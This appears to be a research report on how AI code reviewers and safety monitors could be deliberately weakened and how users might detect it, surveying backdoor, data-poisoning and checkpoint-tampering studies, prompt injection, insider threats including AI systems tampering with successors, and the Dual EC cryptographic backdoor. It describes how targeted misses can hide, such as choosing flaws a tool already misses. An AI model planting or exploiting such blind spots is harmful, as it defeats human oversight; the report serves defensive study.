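# How to tell whether an AI auditing tool has been deliberately weakened

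## AI auditing tools and what it means to weaken one

An AI auditing tool is an AI system built to find faults in something else. The two main kinds are code reviewers, which read software and report security flaws, and safety monitors, which read another AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flag what looks unsafe. Companies act on what these tools report and, increasingly, on the absence of a report. Anyone who wants a flaw to go unnoticed therefore has a reason to tamper with the tool instead of disguising the flaw. Working out whether the tool's users could detect the tampering draws on computer security, cryptography and machine learning.

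### What the tools read and report

In code review, a programmer proposes a change to a body of software (a pull request), colleagues read it and comment, and the change joins the main code, or "merges", once someone approves it. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) traces the practice to the inspections that Fagan formalised at IBM in 1976.

An AI code reviewer does the work of one of those colleagues. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for one such product, describes a tool that reads a project's repository and posts comments on the pull request. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, an announcement from March 2026, several AI agents search for bugs in parallel, check the candidates to weed out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The programmer gets one overview comment and notes on particular lines, after about 20 minutes on average. Copilot,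 a rival product from the code-hosting site GitHub, also reads linked issues and other pull requests for context, according to the company's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

The programmer who wrote the change relies on the AI's review, and so does the human reviewer who reads it before deciding how closely to check the code. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large multinational software company. Of those who answered questions about AI review, 46% said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on the AI. The people who run the software also rely on the review, though most will never see it.

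A safety monitor checks an AI system while it runs. It reads users' requests, the system's answers or its actions, such as the commands it runs, and outputs an alarm, a score or a decision to block. The company running the system and anyone the system could harm rely on the monitor. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from secret modification, treats such monitoring as the defence to use when operators cannot be certain about a model. They accept that the model may be compromised and try to catch bad behaviour as it happens. A weakened monitor would remove that defence and leave operators relying on a model that may be compromised.

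### How far code review has passed to AI

AI now writes a large part of the code that needs reviewing. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that, by GitHub's own count, AI agents wrote the first drafts of more than 40% of the site's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

Reviewing has moved in the same direction. GitHub reported that by March 2026 Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. In August the company extended automatic review to pull requests written by bots (GitHub, *Copilot code review*, 2026). Five days later, it announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the number a project requires before merging (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by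 default.

Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers in July and August 2026 at one company with unusually free access to AI. Of these developers, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% of whom worked in organisations that rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored that survey, so the figure deserves some caution.

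How much people still read is harder to determine. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects on GitHub from early 2024 to mid-2026. Throughout that period, about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use received a review. For accounts that submit pull requests in bulk with automation tools, the rate fell below 30%. The gap between ordinary AI-assisted changes and the rest was about 8 percentage points, and it disappeared when the analysis weighted for contributors. But by June 2026, the rate of comments had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on the others.

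Practice inside AI companies is also shifting. In March Anthropic described approval as "still a human call". InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the autumn Claude was writing roughly 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and that the team held that nobody has a complete mental picture of that code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team now combines automated checks and AI review with human approval that depends on the risk of the change. Monperrus would go further, reserving human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. By contrast, the security organisation OWASP and the Debian project, which maintains a widely used version of Linux, both require a human to review every change.

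### The terms, with one example

Suppose a company runs an AI reviewer over software that contains 1,000 flaws. Forty of them are missing permission checks, where the program lets a user do something without verifying that the user is allowed to. Software with these flaws can still appear to work normally.

Recall is the share of existing flaws that a tool reports. A false positive is a report of a flaw that does not exist. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives GitHub's estimates that three versions of its reviewer caught 57%, 61% and 67% of the issues in the company's tests. In the version with the fewest false positives, 75% of comments pointed to real issues. A good commercial reviewer can therefore still miss a third or more of the issues.

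Suppose the example company's reviewer has a recall of 67% on every kind of flaw. It reports 670 flaws, about 27 of them missing permission checks. Someone then alters the tool so that it never reports a missing permission check but otherwise works as before. It now reports 643 flaws, and overall recall falls from 67% to 64.3%, a smaller difference than between any two versions of GitHub's product. Recall on missing permission checks falls from 67% to zero, but only a tester who measures that kind of flaw separately will see it.

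A targeted miss is a failure to report certain flaws, deliberately built into an auditing tool. In Banerjee and Aarne's terms, it is a form of "model subversion", the planting of specific harmful behaviour, rather than "model sabotage", making a model worse in general, which they consider relatively easy to spot with performance tests.

A targeted miss can also be narrower, so that the altered reviewer overlooks missing permission checks only in files with a particular feature. That feature is then a trigger, and the hidden behaviour it activates is a backdoor, which only someone with secret knowledge can reliably use. If the tool ignores every missing permission check, any attacker who finds one benefits, and a tester who measures recall for each kind of flaw will see zero recall for that kind. With a backdoor, recall on missing permission checks looks normal in every test that doesn't include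 the trigger.

The tests someone can run on an AI reviewer depend on their access to it. With black-box access, a tester can only submit code and read the reviewer's comments. Most customers have only this access when the reviewer runs on its maker's servers. With white-box access, a tester can also see the model's structure and its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine what the model does. The developer has this access, as does anyone using a model whose weights are public. White-box access allows more kinds of search, but it does not guarantee success. Cryptographers have precisely defined "undetectable" and proved that, for some kinds of model, a backdoor can meet that definition even when the examiner sees everything.

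### A reported flaw and a silence

Anyone with the relevant skill can check a reported flaw, and after that nobody needs to trust the tool that reported it. The report names a place in the code, and the reader can look there, run the program or ask for a second opinion. In a case Pogorelec recounts, one AI reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. Another reviewer opened a different file, found that the app already handled missing products, and had grounds to drop the warning. Checking can be slow, but it can be finished. Researchers at the security company Forescout spent about 10 hours on automated analysis of networking software and about 80 more on validation, and confirmed 99 vulnerabilities among 312 candidates.

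When an auditing tool reports no flaws, the programmer has no finding to check. As of March 2026, Copilot made no comment in 29% of its reviews, which GitHub presents as a virtue because developers tire of trivial remarks. Some of those changes were surely clean, but the tool will have missed something in others. A flaw can also go unreported after part of the tool has found it. The cheapest version of Copilot's reviewer runs four reviewers and publishes a comment only when enough of them agree, so a bug that one reviewer spots may never reach the programmer. This is an openly stated design choice, but to the programmer the result looks the same as a clean review, and so would a flaw that the tool had been deliberately made to miss.

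A simple calculation shows how much the difference matters. Ignoring false positives, suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes are missing a permission check.

| Reviewer | Recall on this kind of flaw | Changes passed in silence | Share of those with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and unaltered | 67% | 933 | 3.5% |
| Poor and unaltered | 20% | 980 | 8.2% |
| Altered to miss this kind | 0% | 1,000 | 10% |

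When the good reviewer flags nothing, the chance that a given change is flawed falls from 10% to 3.5%, but when the altered one flags nothing, the chance stays at 10%. The programmer sees the same message in both cases, and has to know the reviewer's recall already to judge how much the message should reassure them.

The usual measures of quality do not help much either. GitHub tracks whether developers give Copilot's comments a thumbs-up and whether they fix the flagged issues before merging. Both measures cover only the comments Copilot posted, so they do not count flaws it never mentioned. GitHub also tests against known code issues, which does measure misses, but only for the kinds of issue in the test set. A colleague may notice a missed flaw later, or an attacker may use it, but the miss would not seem unusual. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of respondents said that at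 least half the time AI comments failed to catch all the important issues.

The same is true of a safety monitor. Staff can read a conversation that the monitor flagged and decide whether the alarm was right. But if the monitor is used so that staff don't have to read everything, nobody reads the conversations it doesn't flag.

### What counts as weakening

An AI auditing tool that fails to report a missing permission check has not necessarily been tampered with. Unaltered tools also make mistakes. A tool may lack knowledge of the project that human reviewers have, or it may not see the relevant file. Monperrus points out that when the same family of models writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may overlook the very mistakes that the writer tends to make. Such gaps can be systematic and limited to a single kind of flaw, so they can look just like a targeted miss even though nobody intended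 them.

Text in the code under review can also mislead a tool that nobody has altered. Language models take instructions in ordinary language, so a reviewer built on one may follow an instruction that an attacker has left in the code. This is called prompt injection, and Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves it. Injected text is easy to confuse with a trigger, since both are features of the input that stop the tool from reporting problems. Testing the same input on a clean copy of the tool would separate them in principle, though few users have a copy they know to be clean. Injected text can mislead the clean copy too, whereas a trigger has no effect on it.

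Hijacking an auditing tool is different from weakening it. A code reviewer needs to read a company's private repositories and comment on its pull requests. Someone who takes over the tool's software could use that access to copy source code or passwords while the reviewer keeps reporting flaws as well as before. The remedies are ordinary software security measures, such as limiting what the tool can reach and monitoring where it sends data.

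The rest of this report covers the remaining case, a tool that someone has altered so that it misses certain flaws. It discusses the other three cases only where they make this one harder to recognise.

### Who could alter a tool, and when

An auditing tool passes through many hands before it reads its first line of a customer's code.

| Party | Stage | What the party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Gathering of training data | Text and code from which the model learns |
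| Insider at the developer | Training, testing, storage, release | Whatever that person's job gives access to |
| Developer, as a company | Every stage up to release, and later updates | The model, its instructions and the rules for which findings to publish |
| Distributor | Delivery, hosting, updates | The copy that customers actually use |

Anyone who publishes on the internet may be a "data supplier", because developers train models on enormous amounts of public text and code. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later went into the training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. Users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. The researcher worked alone and needed no access to the company. But an outsider cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the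 intended effect. The data that developers use later in training, to shape a finished model's behaviour, comes mostly from private sources, and tampering with it generally takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less carefully than the public data because they expect attacks from outside.

Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about senior insiders. An executive can often override security controls and explain unusual access as business. There is then little difference between the insider and the developer itself, and safeguards that the developer runs on its own staff become much less effective. Banerjee and Aarne also count AI systems with their own aims as possible insiders, since a model that helps build its successor could tamper with it. They judged that current models probably lacked the ability to do this, but expected that this might soon change.

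Any of these parties may be acting for someone else. Banerjee and Aarne think a state is the most likely, because states have money, patience and experience in recruiting insiders. They largely discount ordinary criminals because they expect corrupting a model to pay less than ransomware or theft. Their estimate covers advanced AI models in general, and it may understate the threat from criminals to a code reviewer that many banks share. If the reviewer never reported a certain kind of flaw, a thief who knew which kind could make a lot of money from it.

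## What has been shown about weakened AI reviewers and monitors

How well a targeted miss can hide depends on how often an unaltered tool would miss the same kind of flaw anyway.

### How often unaltered tools miss flaws

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven detection tools on 265 known vulnerabilities from real software. Five were specialised detectors built around language models, and four were traditional analysers that work from fixed rules. The other two, which found the most vulnerabilities, were general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4).

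| Kind of flaw | Known cases | Recall, Claude Code | Recall, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak (the program never releases memory it reserved) | 50 | 80% | 68% |
| Use after free (it uses memory it has already released) | 25 | 36% | 40% |
| Null dereference (it follows a pointer that leads nowhere) | 35 | 46% | 63% |
| Path traversal (users can reach files outside the permitted folder) | 49 | 90% | 76% |
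| Command injection (users can run system commands) | 11 | 45% | 18% |
| Cross-site scripting (users can insert scripts into web pages) | 28 | 64% | 50% |
| Code injection (users can run program code) | 17 | 88% | 41% |
| Resource leak (the program never closes a file or connection) | 50 | 90% | 78% |

Claude Code found 192 of the 265 flaws (72%), but its recall ranged from 36% to 90% depending on the kind of flaw. To avoid detection, someone who wanted to make the tool miss one kind of flaw would do best to choose a kind it already handles badly. Suppose a tester tries five flaws of one kind and the tool reports none of them. If its misses are independent, an unaltered tool with 80% recall would do this about three times in 10,000, so the tester would have good reason to be suspicious. An unaltered tool with 36% recall would do it about one time in nine. The 36% is based on 25 cases, so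 the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 55%.

Li and colleagues traced 40 of Claude Code's 45 misses in C and C++ to two causes. Either the agent did not recognise a function specific to the project, such as a custom memory allocator, or it knew the function but never examined the place where the program misused it. The missed flaws tended to be in larger files. For example, both agents missed a memory leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines.

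The researchers then gave the agents a list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory. Recall on memory leaks rose from 80% to 96% for Claude Code and from 68% to 90% for Codex. A similar test could help investigate a suspicious gap in what a tool detects. If the tool misses flaws because it lacks information, supplying that information should help, whereas a tool built to ignore those flaws might still miss them. The test would not be conclusive, because some unintentional misses are errors of reasoning. In one case, Claude Code classified some code as safe because the program released the memory later in the code, although the program could exit before the release.

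A developer can also lower a tool's recall legitimately, to reduce false alarms. On C and C++ projects under active development, Li and colleagues estimated that 74% of Claude Code's warnings were false, against 9% of Codex's. (Codex did most of the labelling, and people checked a sample.) Claude Code's users might well want fewer warnings. An insider who made the tool miss particular flaws could present the change as that kind of improvement.

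Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are no longer their makers' newest models, so these figures may not describe current tools. In the study's one comparison of older and newer models, replacing the specialised detectors' original models with GPT-5.4 barely improved recall. One detector, IRIS, found 24 of the 49 path traversal flaws with GPT-4 and 23 with GPT-5.4. Codex, also running GPT-5.4, found 37. Recall therefore depends on how a tool searches the code as well as on the model it uses.

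### Reviewers and monitors weakened in the laboratory

Researchers have deliberately weakened both a safety monitor and a code reviewer. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered a guardrail model, a small model that labels text as safe or unsafe, so that it labeled unsafe text as safe 83.9% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary text stayed at 92.7%.

The unaltered guardrail was already weak, passing 45% of the same unsafe text, so the alteration accounts for a little under 40 percentage points of the 83.9%. The researchers also report this result as 82.9% in a table and 89% in their summary. The model had only about a billion parameters, or individual weights, which is tiny by current standards.

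Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, altered a small code reviewer so that the number of marked vulnerable files it flagged fell from 16 of 18 (0.89) to 7 of 18 (0.39). Its general abilities held up in a spot check on one benchmark. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but 18 files are too few to estimate its size precisely. The small model was also a poor reviewer to begin with, and wrongly flagged 3 of 18 clean files.

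Even a reviewer that could not read the vulnerable code at all flagged 5 of the 18 files, either because something seemed to be missing or by guessing at the flaw from the surrounding code. The altered reviewer was therefore almost completely blind to the marked code, though it still raised some alarms. A customer who saw those alarms might conclude that the tool was working.

The effect also appeared in a much larger model. A reviewer with 80 billion parameters flagged all 18 files before it was altered and 8 afterward, which matched the result for a reviewer that could not read the code. In Russinovich's full benchmark tests, the altered model scored 0.1 points higher than the original on a broad test of knowledge and 1.1 points lower on school mathematics. A buyer who compared the two versions on general benchmarks would have had little reason to prefer the original.

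Other experiments suggest that an insider or a hired annotator is a more serious threat than someone who can only publish text. Tong and colleagues also altered AI judges, models that grade other models' answers, to favour one model's answers. When the simulated attacker had full control of the judge's training data, as an insider might, the average grade rose from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5 in the most successful version. An attacker who could write some of the training examples and choose their grades, as a dishonest annotator might, raised the average in all three versions tested, in one of them from 2.4 to 4.6. When the attacker could only place text on websites and hope that the developer collected it, the best result was a rise from 1.3 to 2.3, and in two other versions the grade fell slightly.

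Some of these alterations had visible side effects. The unaltered judge agreed with a reference model on 42.5% of ordinary answers. Agreement rose slightly in the most successful version but fell to 25% in another, a loss that routine testing could reveal. Averaging the judge's weights with those of a second model also removed the effect, reducing the share of top grades from 93.8% to zero, even though the researchers had altered the second model too.

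In all these experiments the researchers played the attacker, so they chose the weakness, controlled the model and knew what to test for afterwards. A real attacker would also have to get the altered model past the developer's checks and keep the weakness in place through later updates. The research is also young. For their security review, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works on AI judges and selected 45. Some of these use AI judges as a defence or to measure results, so fewer than 45 concern attacks on the judges.

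### How much poisoned data is needed

Poisoned data is training material that someone has prepared to plant a behaviour in a model. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

In 2025 Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every size. This held even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. One hundred documents did not work reliably at any size.

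The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the full paper on the experiments, reports that further training on clean data weakened the backdoor somewhat.

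A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a more harmful behaviour, making an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The backdoor survived later training on only clean data. An agent with 4 billion parameters produced the command on 92.7% of test prompts in one setting and 10.5% in another. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the success rate per attempt would be lower. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability.

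In this experiment, 0.1% of the text came to roughly 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 in the other study. When the researchers used 2,500 documents in the harder setting, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The two studies measured success differently, but they suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour being implanted. The figure of 250 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many documents it would take to weaken a code reviewer.

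The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the easier setting, Hu and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a milder behaviour, a preference for one named thing over another, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two larger ones kept less than 15%. The results may differ because of the behaviour, the instruction tuning or the range of model sizes. Neither study tested a model close to the size of a leading commercial one.

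Adding clean data is not a reliable defence either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes experiments with a planted behaviour, answering in German when a trigger appeared. Models trained only on poisoned examples did not learn the behaviour, but models trained on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples did, showing it in up to 58.7% of responses in one series of tests. The experiments used fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. A developer who fine-tunes a general model into a code reviewer therefore can't assume that a large share of clean examples will cancel the effect of a few poisoned ones.

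None of these data experiments planted a targeted miss. A model can memorise a fixed response such as a command or a burst of gibberish, but a reviewer with a targeted miss has to recognise a kind of flaw in unfamiliar code and leave it out of an otherwise normal report. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether behaviour that a model cannot simply memorise would last as well through later training.

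### Altered copies of finished models

An attacker can also tamper with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, instead of the original training. Microsoft published two pieces of research on this threat in November 2026. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the first, in which a small change to the weights made an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The agent otherwise behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. The attacker would need permission to change the stored model, which a stolen account could provide, so the models a company develops itself are exposed as well as those it downloads.

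According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), agents running on the most capable AI models can identify such changes. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead coding agents to run malicious code.

These results matter for auditing tools because a code reviewer may use the same kind of model as a coding agent. But they show models taking actions they should not take, such as running an unexpected command, which can show up in logs or trip a security control. A reviewer that stays silent about a flaw leaves no such sign. The research supports the claim that someone with access to a checkpoint can plant hidden behaviour, but it provides less evidence about how well a reviewer could be made to miss particular flaws.

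### Cases outside the laboratory

None of the research above documents anyone deliberately weakening a deployed AI code reviewer or safety monitor. Russinovich did not attack a deployed system, and Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique that Pogorelec describes. The closest real case is the DeepSeek R1 incident that Banerjee and Aarne cite, but that model was a general assistant, and the planted text did not make an auditing tool overlook flaws.

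In the known attacks on AI developer tools, attackers hijacked the software but did not alter the model's judgement. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two malicious releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building AI agents stole login credentials for cloud and code-hosting services. *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (Microsoft, 2026) analyses an add-on that used Claude Code's name and gave attackers lasting remote access to programmers' computers. The attackers who compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, also sought credentials.

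The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has deliberately weakened an AI auditing tool. Password-stealing malware has to send the passwords somewhere, and investigators can find the code and trace the traffic. An auditing tool that deliberately misses a particular flaw leaves no such trail, and anyone who later found the flaw could easily mistake the miss for an ordinary error.

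## How cryptographic standards were weakened and how it came to light

Encryption, unlike AI auditing, has several documented cases of deliberate weakening. A weakened cipher still encrypts and decrypts messages correctly, so its users don't notice that someone else is reading them. People who use a code reviewer would have much the same difficulty noticing that it had been weakened.

The case with the fullest public record is Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied it, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets security standards for civilian government computers, published it in 2006. The NSA protects American government communications and also intercepts foreign ones, so it can gain from either a weak standard or a strong one.

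### What a random number generator does

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, and software makes those keys from random numbers. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes the usual method, in which a computer collects a small amount of physical randomness and an algorithm stretches it into as many numbers as the software needs. The algorithm keeps a secret number called its state. At each step it computes an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. These steps are fixed, so anyone who learns the state can compute every later output.

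Some of a random number generator's outputs are public. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two machines send each other unencrypted random numbers before they agree on a secret key, and the same generator may produce both the public numbers and the key. A generator is therefore safe only if nobody can work out its internal state from a public output.

Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding P to itself s times gives a point written sP. Computing sP from s is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from sP when the numbers are large. In simplified form, if the state is s, Dual EC outputs sQ and takes sP as its next state. (The real algorithm keeps only one coordinate of each point and drops 16 bits of every output.)

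The danger comes from the relation between the two points. Some number d always exists for which P = dQ. If P and Q are random, nobody knows d or can feasibly compute it, but the people who chose the points could have known it. Someone who knows d can take a public output, sQ, and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

Multiplying the generator's output by d gives its next state. Suppose that d is 3, so P equals 3Q, and the current state is 5. The generator outputs 5Q, and its next state is 5P, which equals 15Q. An observer who knows d can triple the output to get 15Q without learning that the state was 5. Dropping 16 bits of the output adds little protection, because the observer has to try at most 65,536 possibilities. For anyone who doesn't know d, working out the state is as hard as it should be.

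In 2014 Bernstein and colleagues, with a larger group, tested this attack on real software for secure web connections. The real d is not public, so they replaced the points in each product with a pair whose d they knew. On a cluster of 16 processors, recovering the state took under three seconds for one version of BSAFE, RSA Security's software library, about an hour for another, and between one and three hours for Microsoft's library. The method also works on recordings of past connections. A certified version of the widely used OpenSSL library failed its own self-test whenever someone switched Dual EC on, so probably nobody used Dual EC there.

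### From draft to withdrawal

In an early 2015 talk, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey said that NIST and NSA staff had worked together on two sets of standards for random number generation. The first, for a banking industry committee called X9, began in 1998 and made little progress until about 2003. NIST began its own version, which names Kelsey as one of its two authors, in 2005. The final NIST document offered four generators, and two of them, including Dual EC, came from the NSA.

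The international standards body ISO adopted Dual EC even earlier. By the summer of 2003, ISO had a nearly finished draft on random numbers. The draft did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with the NSA's points. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005. As far as Bernstein and colleagues could find, no document published at the time named the NSA as the source of Dual EC.

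In October 2004, Kelsey asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, a cryptographer who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. That private key would be the secret number relating the two points. Johnson added that a public method could have produced Q instead, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and barred him from discussing it publicly.

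Others soon found the problem independently. By January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had described it in a patent application, and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to X9 that year. NIST published the standard in June 2006. Certicom's application, which clearly explained the backdoor, appeared online that July, but hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013.

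Dual EC also had a visible fault. In March 2006 the Norwegian mathematician Kristian Gjøsteen showed that its outputs were measurably biased. The practical effect was small, but a random number generator should have no such bias. NIST could have removed it by discarding more of each output, which would also have closed the backdoor because an observer would have had too many missing bits to guess. NIST published the standard that June with the bias intact.

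A revision in March 2007 made the generator easier to exploit. The original version let software mix in extra input, such as the time, before each request, which often made the outputs impossible to predict. The revision added one more update of the state after each request, which made prediction possible again. The official purpose of the extra update was to limit the damage if someone stole the generator's state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have given better protection against theft without helping an eavesdropper.

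In August 2007 Ferguson and Dan Shumow, also of Microsoft, explained the possible backdoor at a major cryptography conference. The security writer Bruce Schneier then advised readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm.

Most academic cryptographers regarded Dual EC as dead by the end of that year, but it still appeared in commercial software and was the default generator in BSAFE. On September 5, 2013, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual EC, about six years after the public warning. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default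 in BSAFE. NIST proposed removing the algorithm in April 2014 and published the revised standard in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

### Why the warnings did not stop it

In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* (December 2013), Kelsey recalled that when someone raised the trapdoor at an X9 meeting, it "didn't seem like a real threat". The obvious remedy was to generate new points P and Q in a way anyone could verify. But at least one company had already built products with the original points, so the committee kept those and let other users generate their own, which nobody did as far as Kelsey knew.

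The standard gave companies little reason to generate their own points. It recommended the original points, supposedly to avoid weak ones, and products needed to include those points to pass government certification. A company that acted on the warning would have gained nothing with its customers and risked delaying its certificate. The stated reason for keeping the points was also unconvincing, because two machines can communicate using different random number generators, so new points would not have stopped existing products from working.

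Kelsey later listed four causes. NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it. The editors discounted outside criticism. Dual EC had a champion on the X9 editing committee who wanted existing products to comply. The records were too poor for anyone to follow a complaint through years of drafting. Kelsey's notes on an early draft show how dependent NIST was on the NSA. Beside a passage on Dual EC's security, he wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for help from "one of the NSA guys".

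After the leaks, NIST asked outside experts to investigate. Their reviews appear in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). NIST staff told them that the agency had asked whether it believed there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. Answering that would have required only mathematics that X9 members had known since 2005, rather than a judgement about the NSA's intentions.

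### What remains unproved about Dual EC

Anyone who knows d can provably predict Dual EC's output, and the 2014 experiments showed that the attack works in practice. Kelsey has confirmed that P and Q came from the NSA. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA kept d or used it to read a message.

Evidence of intent comes mainly from the press. The *New York Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. RSA Security denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator. Richard George, a former technical director on the defensive side of the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and had no objection to others using different points. This innocent explanation is hard to reconcile with the certification rule or with a payment to make Dual EC a commercial default.

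George also said that no critic had generated new points and recovered a generator's state in practice, but Bernstein and colleagues had posted such results the month before. As of 2015, they knew of no public comment from the NSA on the payment, the certification rule or the instruction to Johnson. That year Michael Wertheimer, a research director at the NSA, wrote in a mathematics journal that the agency's failure to drop its support for Dual EC was "regrettable", but he did not admit to a backdoor.

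The outside reviewers drew different conclusions from this evidence. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor and that NIST had acted in good faith. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs in NIST's account that either agency had deliberately undermined the algorithm. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, called NIST negligent but said he had too little information to rule out complicity. Preneel had not seen the agency's internal documents on the standard, and the review took only a few months.

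### Juniper, GEA-1 and Crypto AG

In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. One of the changes let an attacker decrypt traffic that customers sent between their offices. The firewalls used Dual EC, but Juniper had replaced the NSA's Q with its own. A second generator was supposed to process the output before it became visible, which would have made Dual EC harmless, but Stephen Checkoway and colleagues found in 2016 that a programming error skipped that step. In 2012 someone had swapped Juniper's Q for another, and whoever knew the matching secret number could then read the traffic. Felten had warned in 2014 that letting companies supply their own points would let a dishonest company or employee plant a backdoor, though at Juniper it may have been an intruder who did so.

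GEA-1 was a cipher that protected mobile internet traffic on early digital phone networks. A European standards body, ETSI, designed it in 1998 and kept the design secret. In 2021 Christof Beierle and colleagues, who had obtained the design from a source, showed that its 64-bit key gave only 40 bits of protection, so an eavesdropper would have about 17 million times fewer possibilities to try than with a full-strength 64-bit key. The researchers also generated many random ciphers of the same general type and found none nearly as weak, so they concluded that the weakness was very unlikely to be an accident. ETSI then said that the designers had limited the cipher's strength to comply with export rules.

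Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported, largely from an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. They had its machines rigged so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s and the CIA stayed until 2018. Customers had suspected something long before the 2020 reports. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, and a newspaper described the rigging in 1995, but the company went on selling machines for another two decades.

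| Case | Who could have planted the weakness | What exposed it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual EC | The NSA, which supplied the points | Outside analysis, then leaked documents | 7 years, from the standard to NIST's advice against it |
| Juniper | Someone able to change the firewall's code | Juniper's review of its own code | About 3 years |
| GEA-1 | The committee that designed the cipher | Outside analysis of a design that a source supplied | 23 years, from design to published analysis |
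| Crypto AG | The company's secret owners | Leaked internal histories | Almost 50 years |

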